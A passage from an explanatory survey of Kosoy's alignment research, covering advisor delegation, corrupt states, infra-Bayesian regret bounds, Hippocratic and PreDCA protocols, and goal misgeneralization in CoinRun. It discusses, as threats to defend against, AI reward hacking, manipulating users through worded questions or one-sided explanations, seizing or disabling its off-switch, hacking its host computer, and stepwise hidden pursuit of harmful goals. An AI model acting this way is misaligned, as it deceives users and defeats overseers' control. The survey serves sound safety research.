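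Because only the sum matters, the advisor can behave arbitrarily in a corrupt state if the robot can get there only by an action that the operator would never take. The infinite reluctance at that step outweighs any later loss.

This version also allows for partial corruption. The advisor no longer has to expect the worst from a corrupted agent, but still has to avoid actions that lead to corruption, in proportion to the damage it would do. Suppose t = 10,000, and flattering reports make the operator underrate the loss from each action by 0.00001, a tenth of one step's reward. Over the rest of the horizon, the error adds up to about 0.1. It is then enough if the operator, in deciding whether to send the first flattering report, would have acted as though the loss from sending it were 0.1 greater than it really was. With β = 1,000, this added loss makes the report less likely by a factor of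 e^100.

### Corrupt states as traps

If the agent observes its reward, corruption can affect the reward and the advisor at the same time. Kosoy's October 2017 post on sane advisors divides the states of each hypothesis into corrupt and uncorrupt ones. The agent starts in an uncorrupt state, and in every such state the following must hold:

- No action that the advisor might take can lead to a corrupt state.
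- The advisor meets the two conditions for sanity, in their slightly weaker 2017 form.
- At least one nearly optimal action is certain to keep the agent out of corrupt states.

Kosoy assumes nothing about the advisor or the reward in corrupt states. Any two hypotheses must assign the same reward to a situation that is uncorrupt under both, but they may differ on which situations are corrupt.

The algorithm needs only a small change. In each hypothesis, the designer replaces all corrupt states with a single state that has a reward of 0 and no exit, so that corruption becomes an ordinary trap. Since true rewards are never negative, the agent's total true reward is at least as high as its total reward in the modified model. The exponent in the regret bound is still 1/4.

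Suppose the cleaning robot has two hypotheses: the photograph is a legitimate improvement and the score of 1 is a true reward, or the photograph corrupts the reward. The robot can't tell which is true by trying the photograph, because the score would be 1 either way, but it can learn from what the operator does. If the photograph were the best option, a sane operator would hang it up with a probability above ε, whereas an operator who knew that it corrupted the reward would never do so. Suppose ε = 0.05, the hypotheses start out equally likely, and the operator otherwise always sweeps. After 90 delegations in which the operator never hangs the photograph, the probability that it is legitimate falls below 1%. If η is 0.01, the robot then discards that hypothesis and sweeps from then on.

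Kosoy's 2019 paper did not include corrupt states. In a discussion of her research agenda, a critic doubted that the approach is much progress against reward hacking if the advisor must never explore any state where hacking could occur. Kosoy asked whether an agent should explore a state in which somebody has scrambled a person's brain to make them give high rewards, and the critic agreed that it should not. In her view, an agent that hacks its reward can be described as not knowing where the reward signal stops being true, though it may also seem to act against people on purpose. The advisor's actions supply this knowledge.

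The critic also asked whether delegation is any safer than having a person review every action, or just does the same thing with less effort. Kosoy answered that the current version is more or less the latter, with a rather conservative reviewer.

### Advisors who are sometimes careless

The conditions are that a sane operator never causes corruption and that the environment never produces it by chance while the operator is in charge. They fail if attackers have a one in ten million chance of seizing the operator's line at every step. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* relaxes them for dangerous states, where it allows departures with probability δ per step. These departures can lead to any state, including a corrupt one.

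Suppose the robot could end the attacks by installing the right lock, which the best policy would do in ten steps on average. With δ and 1 − γ both equal to one in ten million, the bound on regret is about 0.03 before constant factors. An operator who took ten million steps to find the lock would have a 63% chance of losing the line first. The strict conditions apply again once the danger is over, so the theorem does not cover attacks that nobody can stop.

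Kosoy agreed with her critic that the model is extremely simplified, since real corruption comes in degrees and real advisors avoid most but not all of it. She expects a better version to use quantilization, in which an agent chooses at random among good options instead of taking the one that looks best. Everitt and colleagues had already proved a bound on the loss of such an agent. It, too, has to visit every state first, including the corrupt ones. It then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, its loss per step is at most about 0.06, compared with almost 1 for their Bayesian agents.

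Kosoy would instead limit how far the agent's policy can depart from the advisor's. Suppose the limit is that no course of events can be more than 100 times as likely under the agent's policy as under the advisor's. If the advisor has a one in a million chance of causing corruption, the agent's chance is then at most one in 10,000. She has described the idea but has not given a regret bound for it.

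In a later short post, Kosoy proposes dropping the distinction between corrupt and uncorrupt states. Each state gets its own reward function, which assigns a value to every state. A manipulated operator is then treated as someone with different preferences, who may love the photograph they hated the day before. Kosoy models this as a game in which a different player controls the action in each state. The aim is an approximate equilibrium, and the regret is the most that any player could gain by changing strategy. The player in charge before the manipulation would have reason to prevent it, but if it happened anyway, the robot would then serve the manipulated operator's preferences. Kosoy finds this more elegant than her earlier models and suggests trying to prove a regret bound for it.

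### Corruption that the advisor does not foresee

As the photograph shows, Kosoy's agents can avoid corruption that leaves no trace because they rely on what the advisor does before the corruption occurs. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where watching a person is not enough. An agent can move freely between two states. The person prefers state 1, but their actions there have no effect. In state 2, the agent misperceives the person's actions, so the person always seems to want to stay there. The agent cannot tell whether the person likes state 2 or state 2 is corrupt. If it considers corruption less likely, it stays in state 2 forever.

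Delegation would solve this problem for an agent that starts in state 1, because the person could choose the next state directly and the agent would see that they prefer to stay. An agent that starts in state 2 would misperceive this choice as well. Kosoy's theorems exclude that case because they assume the agent starts in an uncorrupted state.

These theorems don't protect the agent from a danger that the advisor doesn't know about. Suppose a new cleaning fluid gives off a vapor that permanently clouds the camera lens, so that every floor looks clean. The operator unknowingly uses the fluid on one delegation in ten. This operator is not sane, because their own actions lead to corruption, so the true hypothesis is not on the robot's list. In every listed hypothesis that allows the operator to use the fluid, the fluid is harmless, so the robot concludes that it is safe and may use it far more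 often than the operator would. The robot never finds out, because the camera keeps reporting a score of 1.

A better rule for delegating would not help here, because the robot would see the same scores and the same behavior from the operator in a world where the fluid is harmless, so it would have to act the same way in both worlds. It needs evidence from another source, such as a second camera or an inspector who looks at the floor. Everitt and colleagues likewise expect agents that draw on several kinds of evidence to be the safest.

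Persuasion is also hard to guard against because the robot can choose which messages to send, even if it may send only those the operator might have written. Kosoy concedes that the diary she proposed for explaining the agent's plans is not a sufficient defense against manipulation, because the agent could write down only the arguments for a plan.

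## Infra-Bayesian theory: guarantees when no hypothesis is exactly true

Kosoy's guarantees for delegation require one of the agent's hypotheses to be exactly true. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives two reasons why an agent smaller than its world cannot ensure this. The world contains the agent's own hardware and often other agents just as complex, so a complete model of it would not fit inside the agent. An agent with a perfect model of itself could also look up the model's prediction of its next action and then do something else. Learning theorists call an environment non-realizable if it is not among the learner's hypotheses.

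Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that any realistic theory of agents in the physical world has to deal with such environments. A commenter objected that a learner can sometimes identify a rule that is too complex for it to compute. For example, one rule might label each network with the size of its largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and another with the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can tell them apart by asking for the label of a network of 100 points that are all connected, which is 100 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The reply was that such cases are rare, and that it is very unlikely anyone will find a set of hypotheses that a designer can specify, that an agent can learn, and that includes an exact description of the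 universe.

### Confident and wrong

Lacking the true hypothesis does not always harm a learner. In Gelb's example, a learner watches a coin and assumes that every toss has the same unknown probability of heads, with all values equally likely at first. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, this probability converges to 1/2, which is the best approximation among the learner's hypotheses.

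Now suppose that the coin lands in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After the run of 1,024 heads, the learner has seen 1,365 heads in 2,047 tosses. It is about 95% sure that the probability of heads is between 0.65 and 0.69, but the next 2,048 tosses are all tails. After those tosses, it is even more certain that the probability is about 1/3, but the next 4,096 tosses are all heads.

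This kind of confidence can be fatal where there are traps. In the earlier example with the lamp, Kosoy's agent treats green as evidence that action a is safe and red as evidence that b is. Suppose b is the safe action but the lamp follows the doubling pattern, starting with green. After 26 results, green leads by six, so the agent discards the hypothesis that b is safe and soon takes a, unless the advisor has already taken b. There is a 26% chance that the advisor has not taken b by then. If one of the two hypotheses were exactly true, the risk would be at most 8%.

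### Credal sets and the worst case

Alexander Appel and Kosoy introduced infra-Bayesian theory in 2020, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. It allows a hypothesis to leave some questions open. The simplest such hypothesis is a credal set, a much older idea, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The agent gives no distribution in the set more weight than another, and judges each option by its lowest expected reward across the set.

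Suppose a coin's probability of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. A ticket that pays $100 on heads is then worth $40 to the agent, and one that pays $100 on tails is worth $30. For a Bayesian, the two values must add up to $100. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that people often value bets in the infra-Bayesian way. In the Ellsberg paradox, they pay less for a bet on an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls than for the same bet on an urn they know is half red, whichever color they bet on.

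Randomizing can also help an agent with a credal set, although it never helps an agent with a single distribution. If the agent is offered one of the two tickets for free, it can toss its own fair coin to choose between them. Its expected payment is then $50, whatever the first coin's bias.

Gelb shows how a credal set can protect an agent from a better-informed opponent. The opponent has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks the agent one of them. The agent wins $1.10 if it answers correctly, loses $1 if it doesn't, and may refuse to bet. A Bayesian agent that thinks the choice of question is unrelated to how it would answer expects to gain 5 cents. But the opponent can predict both the correct answers and the agent's answers, and it asks a question the agent will get wrong whenever there is one. This happens three quarters of the time, so the agent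 loses 47.5 cents on average. If the agent's credal set includes every way the opponent might choose, the agent expects to lose money on any bet in the worst case, so it refuses.

### Infradistributions

Credal sets cause a problem when the agent learns something halfway through a plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives 1. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and bets on red or black, receiving 1 if the bet is right.

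Before the draw, planning to bet on black is best. This plan wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability exactly 2/3, whereas planning to bet on red may win only 1/3 of the time. If the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution in its credal set by Bayes' rule, the probability of black could be 0, since there may be no black balls, while the probability of red is at least 1/3. The agent would therefore switch to red, even though planning to bet on black was best before the draw.

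Infradistributions solve this problem. In the finite version that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use, an infradistribution is a set whose members each consist of a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and a constant b. A member assigns to a reward function f the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b

and the agent again goes by the lowest value in the set. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent removes them from μ but adds the reward they would have contributed to b.

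If there are k black balls in the urn, this leaves a weight of k/90 on black and 30/90 on red, with b = (60 − k)/90. Betting on black is worth 2/3 for every k, while betting on red is worth only 1/3 if k = 60. The agent therefore keeps to its plan. In general, it must also rescale the values after an update, but that changes nothing here. With a single distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

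### Learning part of the truth

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can assign each action a credal set of probability distributions over its outcomes. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution always stays in that set, even if it changes over time or in response to the agent. For example, the hypothesis that a hot stove burns any hand that touches it can be true without describing the weather. A small model can also be true of a large world. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory posts, describes how to merge the states of an MDP into coarser ones, use credal sets for the details this leaves out, and still get a guarantee for the full MDP.

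Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the regret of a policy π under a hypothesis M over T rounds as

Regret = T × V(M) − (lowest expected total reward of π)

Here V(M) is the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees under M, and the lowest total is taken over all environments consistent with M. An agent learns a class of hypotheses if its average regret goes to zero under each of them. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and if one guarantees 0.5 per round and another 0.7, the agent has to earn about 0.7.

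*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example where this helps. Suppose the agent observes a bit at each step and loses 10 whenever the bit is 1. It can also take a foolish action, which loses another 1 and achieves nothing. The bit is 1 at every step whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1, such as 4 or 9) and 0 otherwise. A classical agent that considers only environments with finitely many states assigns this sequence a vanishingly small probability. It can therefore have low regret under all its hypotheses and still take the foolish action whenever the sequence appears.

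An infra-Bayesian agent can use the hypothesis that the bit is 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and unrestricted elsewhere. Under this hypothesis, a sensible agent loses at most 6.67 per step. About 61% of whole numbers are square-free, so an agent that responds to the sequence with the foolish action loses 7.08 per step. Its regret is at least 0.41 per step, so no agent that has learned this hypothesis can have the flaw.

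This protection fails if the world is much better than the agent's hypotheses guarantee. If only half of the bits are 1, in a pattern that no other hypothesis describes, a foolish agent loses only 6 per step and has no regret. The essay compares this to someone who believes that an evil deity controls everything except the stove. After some unexplained good luck, this person no longer knows what to think and might as well touch the stove. A hypothesis that limited the average harm from everything other than the stove might help, but it would need a period to average over. Ever longer streaks of good and bad luck can break a limit over any fixed period. A limit over the agent's whole lifetime would depend on the discount factor, and hypotheses are not allowed to depend on it.

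### Proven rates

Most of the explicit rates are for bandits, where an action does not change which options the agent has later. In Kosoy's 2024 example, an agent sets a city's traffic lights every day, and residents drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, and the split may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The agent tries to keep waiting times low for the worst possible split.

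Her algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, picks the one that guarantees the highest reward, and repeats the best action under that hypothesis until the outcomes rule out some of the set. It is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. Over N rounds, its total regret grows like √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The regret grows only like ln N if every false hypothesis that would lead the agent to choose a worse action makes predictions for that action that differ from the true ones by at least a fixed amount.

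These rates require that a finite number of parameters describe the hypotheses, and that each hypothesis restrict only the average outcome, through linear equations such as "the two kinds of trip add up to 0.8". The reward must also be convex in the outcome and not change too steeply. Inequalities such as "at least 0.8" can be much harder to learn. Kosoy constructs a family of them in D dimensions for which regret grows at least like N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is N^0.9 when D = 21.

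Appel and Kosoy's 2025 theory covers many kinds of problem, and for these linear bandits it reduces the dependence on the number of parameters from quadratic to linear. Their prediction method works like a betting market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the total error is limited. With 1,000 hypotheses, the limit is about 12 with 99% probability, in the proof's units. Another bettor profits whenever the predictions are too optimistic. The announcement, *New paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, compares the method to Garrabrant induction, which uses a market to assign probabilities to logical statements.

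The same theory gives a bound for robust MDPs, in which each action has a credal set of possible rewards and next states. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret is at most of order

H × √(S³AT)

ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Allowing for a difference in how the two results scale rewards, the new bound is lower once T exceeds about S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can achieve √T is an open question.

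This bound applies to environments that restart after every episode. For environments that never restart, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* cites a theorem by Kosoy that an agent can learn any class of hypotheses with finitely many states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other however the environment behaves within the hypothesis. Both results therefore exclude traps. The essay gives no rate for environments that never restart.

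### Experiments with worst-case agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems without states. When its belief contained a single distribution, it matched an ordinary Bayesian agent exactly on four two-armed bandits. It also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. However, the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy beforehand.

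In another test, one arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed at least a 0.4 chance of reward. At worst it lost 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm, while a Bayesian agent whose prior favored the first arm could lose 0.5. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm.

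The last test comes closest to the problem of irreversible mistakes. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, each pull of the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a −1,000 reward. The infra-Bayesian agent puts safe and risky worlds into one set without assigning them probabilities, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. "Greedy" agents always take the action that looks best, and the others use Thompson sampling.

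| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
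| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian, because it kept avoiding the better arm. The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the dangerous arm, so the Bayesians with the wrong prior probably kept pulling that arm until the first catastrophe. Their hypotheses included the true one, so the experiment tests a bad prior rather than a missing hypothesis.

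### Why traps remain

The loss of 1,000 is severe but isn't a trap, because the agent can earn as much as before on its next pull. Worst-case reasoning does not remove real traps. An ordinary environment is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis with a single distribution for each action, so the mirror-image pair is also a pair of infra-Bayesian hypotheses, and no agent can have low regret under both.

A designer could instead put both environments into one credal set. The agent's best policy is then to toss a fair coin between a and b, which guarantees an expected total of 1 − γ/2, or 0.505 at γ = 0.99. Its regret is now zero, but only because the standard is lower, and it still falls into the trap half the time.

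If a safe alternative exists, pessimism can stop the agent from exploring. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.01 per step, and an untried action either gives 1 per step forever or ends all reward. If both possibilities are in the credal set, the worst case for the untried action is 0, so the agent always takes the safe action and never learns which possibility is true. Its regret is zero by the infra-Bayesian definition, even if it is missing 99% of the available reward. A Bayesian agent would try the action if it assigned the good case even a 2% chance, and might lose all future reward as a result.

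An advisor could help an agent that avoids an untried action because it might be fatal. If a sane advisor takes the action once, the agent can drop the fatal possibility from its credal set. If the advisor keeps avoiding the action, the agent has evidence that its caution is justified.

No published theorem appears to combine infra-Bayesian hypotheses with delegation. Kosoy's 2019 bound allows traps but requires an exactly true hypothesis, while the infra-Bayesian bounds allow incomplete hypotheses but exclude traps. Parts of the two theories complement each other. For example, the 2019 algorithm needs the advisor's exact probabilities under each hypothesis, but a credal set could state only that the advisor is sane.

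The proof that the agent eventually stops delegating would need more work, because it uses the entropy of a belief that assumes exactly one hypothesis is true. The betting-market argument works without that assumption and might be able to replace this proof. A combined theorem would also have to state what the advisor must avoid. Requiring the advisor to avoid everything that might be fatal under an incomplete hypothesis could leave it unable to act, like the agent. If it only had to avoid what is actually fatal, it would need to know more about the world than any of the agent's hypotheses describe.

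## Alignment protocols built on delegation

A regret bound makes an agent safe only if the quantity it bounds reflects what people want. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme she has pursued since 2018 and reviewed in a 2023 status report, starts from this point. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running collection of notes, describes several protocols in which the agent relies on an advisor who is also its user, the person whose goals it is meant to serve. These proposals lack complete proofs. Most of the arguments for them are sketches, and some parts rest on conjectures.

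### Choosing the criterion first

Kosoy starts with a formal criterion that would make an agent safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet it. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes contrasts this with the more common approach of starting with a particular algorithm, such as a deep neural network, and looking for ways to make it safe.

In her replies to Byrnes, Kosoy compares her method to cryptography. A cryptographer proves that a protocol is secure if some mathematical assumption holds. The proof covers every attack that the model allows, so nobody has to list them. In the same way, if disabling the off-switch would score badly on a criterion that the agent provably meets, Kosoy needs no separate proof about off-switches. She still uses specific failures to check that she has not assumed a problem away. She also allows any algorithm, Bayesian or not, whose average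 regret under some natural prior goes to zero.

The criteria cover only what the agent does through its intended output, such as the text it sends to a screen, and not other actions such as breaking into its own operating system. Kosoy has suggested running the agent under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

### Asking the user about values

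In dialogic reinforcement learning, the agent learns what its user wants by asking questions. The agent is meant to satisfy a "subjective regret bound", which means that as the horizon grows, it comes to do as well, by the user's own values, as the best policy given what the user knows.

The agent writes each question in a formal language that can describe the environment, the user's values and the ways in which the user might be misled. It can ask for the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity. These questions are too complex for most people to read, so the agent adds a translation into ordinary language. For example, an agent moving a hospital's patient records to a new system might translate a formal question about thousands of possible databases as "Does it matter if we lose the dates of old allergy tests?" The user judges whether the translation is accurate and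 then answers if they can. Once the user and the agent agree on a term, the agent can use it to define more complex ones.

A cleverly worded question could manipulate the user. Kosoy would limit this risk with a form of quantilization in which the agent draws a limited number of questions at random and asks the best one. If one random question in 100 is useful and one in a million is manipulative, a sample of 500 has a 99% chance of containing a useful question and a 0.05% chance of containing a manipulative one. This works only if useful questions are much easier to find than harmful ones, which she assumes without proof. To guard against misleading translations, the agent would have to write the best case against each translation. For physical actions, it would begin with a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or imitating a person, and depart from it only as it learned what was safe.

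The designer still has to decide how many questions the agent may draw. In a related proposal for debates between AI systems, Kosoy suggests starting with a very cautious setting. The systems then debate whether to move to a slightly less cautious one, and repeat this until the answer changes from yes to no.

Users may not know the answer, may change their minds, or may contradict themselves. The agent gives later answers priority and asks the user to resolve contradictions. Just before an irreversible step, it asks the user to commit to an answer and explains what would follow from each choice. Before wiping the hospital's old server, it might explain that saving the test dates would take another week, during which the server could fail. If the user later regrets the answer, the agent can only make the best of the resulting situation.

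A variant adds a way to stop the agent if its designers' assumptions are all wrong. The agent assigns a small prior probability to a universe in which all its other assumptions are false and shutting down is far better than any alternative. If it considers it likely enough that the user would ever confirm, while uncorrupted, that this universe is the real one, it shuts down immediately. Kosoy acknowledges that this does not help if the user would realize the mistake only after a catastrophe.

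One reader objected that the design has a lot of parts, and suggested proving that it is the answer to a single formal question. Kosoy was unsure whether this was possible. Most of the parts correspond to separate assumptions about the user, for example that people can be manipulated or have limited access to their own values, and she thought deriving them all from a simple core would be a challenging research programme in itself.

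### Doing no worse than the user alone

In March 2021, Kosoy proposed a more modest criterion, the Hippocratic principle. By the user's own beliefs, an AI should not make things worse than if the user had handled them alone. In simplified notation, it requires

E[max(0, V(user alone) − V(with agent))] ≤ ε

Each V is the expected value, from the user's point of view, of the resulting state in one possible universe. E averages over the agent's prior about which universe is real, and ε is a small number. Only losses count, so the agent cannot offset harm in one universe with benefits in another. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the agent would raise the value by 0.3 in one and lower it by 0.1 in the other. The average effect is positive, but the expected loss is 0.05, so the agent violates the principle for any ε below that. The condition must also hold whenever the user chooses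 to measure the result, so the agent cannot do damage now and repair it later.

An agent that always delegates meets this criterion but achieves nothing. Kosoy sketches a more useful agent under the name Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The agent and the user share the controls and work on a task that either succeeds or fails. The user regularly reports a timeline, which gives her chances of having succeeded or failed by each future date if she carries on alone. These forecasts replace a reward. While it delegates, the agent learns what the user tends to do and how her forecasts change afterwards.

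An agent that only tried to raise the forecasts might impair the user's judgement. One reader gave the example of a pot brownie, which makes the user more optimistic and less likely to succeed. Kosoy counts any such corruption as a failure of the task, so the user's estimate of the chance of failing soon also bounds the chance of corruption. The agent then quantilizes over the best fraction φ of the things the user might do, which makes it at most 1/φ times as likely to cause corruption as the user alone.

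The agent plans in this way only for short periods, because on a hard task most apparent successes might be false. Suppose the user has a 1% chance of really succeeding alone and a 10% chance of being wrongly convinced that she has. If the agent compared complete plans by her final report, about ten in eleven apparent successes would be failures. But she may have almost no chance of being corrupted within a single hour, so a better forecast at the end of that hour is probably genuine.

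This user can be less reliable than a sane advisor. In Byrnes's example, the user plays Russian roulette once and survives. Kosoy's 2019 agent might then play again and again, but a Hippocratic agent is not allowed to, because it must not be more likely to fail than the user.

Kosoy's construction is an informal argument, though she calls it a feasibility proof. It assumes that the agent can learn good models of the user's behavior and forecasts, and that the forecasts are reliable as long as the user is uncorrupted.

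### A task from the first delegation to independent action

Suppose a hospital engineer is moving the patient records with the help of such an agent. The work might go as follows:

1. For several weeks, the agent delegates every step. It learns that the engineer's forecasts usually rise after she tests a transfer on copied data, which she seldom does.
2. One morning, she reports a 40% chance of eventual success and a 0.1% chance of failing within the next hour. Failure includes both destroying the records and anything that would corrupt her forecasts.
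3. The agent draws ten courses of action that she might take in the next hour and picks the one that it expects to lead to the highest forecast. Even if it always picked a disastrous course when one was among the ten, the risk would be at most 1%.
4. It predicts that the forecast will rise to 44% if nothing goes wrong. The chance of success is then at least 0.99 × 44%, or 43.6%, which is better than 40%, so the agent takes over for the hour. If it had predicted only 40.3%, the result would have been 39.9%, and it would have delegated.
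5. After an hour, the engineer reports a new timeline, and the agent repeats the calculation.

If five such hours each raise the forecast by a tenth of its value, the forecast reaches 64%. The total risk stays below 5%, so the overall chance of success is at least 61%. The engineer still has to keep forecasting, even as she types less and less.

The result is sensitive to her estimate of the hourly risk. If that risk is really 1%, the agent's risk in a single hour could be almost 10%, and the chance of success would fall to 39.8%, slightly worse than if she had worked alone. Her estimate would also be hard to check, because she would need about 3,000 hours of work without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than 0.1%, and corruption might go unnoticed.

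### Inferring goals without delegation

In Kosoy's later proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), the agent works out the user's goals from its model of the universe, without requiring the user to answer questions or make forecasts. PreDCA builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of infra-Bayesian theory in which a hypothesis about the universe determines which programs are running in it. A separate definition determines whether a program is an agent and, if so, what goals it has.

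For each hypothesis, the agent looks for its own precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently, such as the engineer who switched it on. The agent then classifies the precursors, discards any hypothesis with a malign precursor, and pursues a combination of the human precursors' goals under the remaining hypotheses. To single out its user, it could look for the nearest precursor, roughly the one it exchanges information with most directly.

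This method is meant to stop two kinds of attack. In the first, the agent manipulates people. Their new goals do not count, because only the people who existed before the manipulation are precursors. The second comes from what Kosoy calls malign simulation hypotheses, in which the agent is inside a simulation run by beings who want to influence what it does in the real world. They could make everything look normal until a false observation would serve their purposes. These beings would count as precursors, since they could have chosen not to run the agent. The agent would classify them as something other than humans, animals or earlier AI systems, and so discard the hypothesis.

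Kosoy lists three main weaknesses. The definition of a precursor may have serious gaps, and she has no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier. The agent would also stop deferring to its users once it was confident it had identified their goals, except where those goals required it to defer. She has since continued this line of work under the names physicalist superimitation and computational superimitation.

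PreDCA replaces delegation as a way to learn what the user wants, but not as a way to avoid fatal mistakes. An agent that knew the engineer's goals perfectly could still destroy the records by running a command it didn't understand. Kosoy therefore suggests combining PreDCA with the Hippocratic principle to keep the agent from causing catastrophes out of ignorance.

### Whether people can judge the agent's plans

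A reader of the Hippocratic proposal objected that the agent could outperform people only by passing through situations that they recognize as good. Chess programs beat people partly by making moves that look bad to them. Kosoy replied that a user may accept a surprising move without understanding it if she has good reason to trust its source, such as an exhaustive search. Without such a reason, the agent would steer between positions that the user likes but could have reached alone only by luck. It would play much better than the user, but not as well as an unrestricted program. Kosoy concedes that such an agent might not be able to compete with an unrestricted one, but thinks it might be good enough.

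The same reader worried that an AI that wanted to turn off the stars might look for a way to do it without frightening people, and build up to it through many steps that each seemed human. The safety bound does weaken with repetition. If the agent can make any one-hour course of action up to ten times as likely as it would be if the user acted alone, it can make a three-hour course up to 1,000 times as likely. A plan with a one in a million chance of being followed by the user alone could then have a one in 1,000 chance.

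Kosoy answered that the agent in her protocol has no distant goal of this kind. In each period, it tries only to improve the user's evaluation at the end of that period. The reader accepted this but noted that the protocol relies heavily on the user's evaluations.

Commenters on Byrnes's post discussed a similar question, whether an agent that copies a person's behavior also shares that person's values. One argued that an exact copy of someone's brain would surely be aligned with them, and that an agent choosing among things the person might do is much like such a copy. Another agreed, provided the agent is only a slightly "lucky" imitation. If it selects too strongly, it becomes an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like behaviors for its own purposes. By this argument, imitation preserves a person's values only when the selection is weak, so the Hippocratic agent depends on the user's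 repeated forecasts as well as on her example.

### Goals and attackers inside the learner

Byrnes accepts that the Hippocratic agent would be safe if its predictions about the user were accurate enough and it could act only through its intended output. His main objection concerns how it would learn to make such predictions. If the user is about to write down a new idea about AI safety, the agent can't predict how her forecasts will change unless it has already had the same idea and worked out its consequences. Byrnes doubts that a program could do this just by adjusting the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. He expects it to need a learner that chooses what to think about, sets itself subgoals and finds out which lines of thought are useful. Such a learner might conclude that taking control of its off-switch would help it understand the subject better.

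Byrnes therefore suspects that no one can prove a regret bound for very capable learners without dealing with such dangers explicitly, and that Kosoy's indirect argument about the off-switch is too easy. Kosoy agrees that an agent has to learn how to direct its own thinking, but she does not think this invalidates her approach. She is trying to formalize the idea with a model in which the agent can run programs on an external computer.

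Kosoy also rejects Byrnes's suggestion that simple Bayesian learners have no room for hidden goals, because malign hypotheses can introduce them. A reader of the PreDCA proposal asked whether a program with its own goals might arise in the shortcuts a practical agent would need to update its beliefs, rather than in any hypothesis. Kosoy replied that the agent would have to use an algorithm proved, or at least conjectured, to converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability. To stop programs from hacking the computer they run on, she would rely on conventional security and on careful assumptions about which programs are likely to be dangerous.

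To deal with malign hypotheses, Kosoy conjectures, and hopes to prove, that an agent and a user who share a universe, can observe each other closely and start from similar priors will come to compatible beliefs. An attacker could then deceive the agent only with a hypothesis that the user would also have reason to believe, and under which the agent would still serve the right person. She points out that the theorem may be circular, because it might require the agent and the user to start with similar goals, which the protocol is supposed to achieve.

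## Experiments with trained agents that can ask for help

In the theorems, an agent decides when to delegate using a list of hypotheses or a measure of how far an input is from familiar ones. A neural network that has learned a task by trial and error usually has neither, so it needs some other sign that it should ask. Researchers have tested such signs in a video game, on small grids, and in programming and office tasks. These experiments address the more basic question of whether trained agents can detect that they need help, and none of them runs Kosoy's algorithm or the distance-based one.

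### An agent that ignores the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a randomly generated level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used the game to show how an agent can learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, and an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, collects it in about 95% of them. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent still jumps over gaps and avoids enemies, but it runs past the coin to the right-hand wall.

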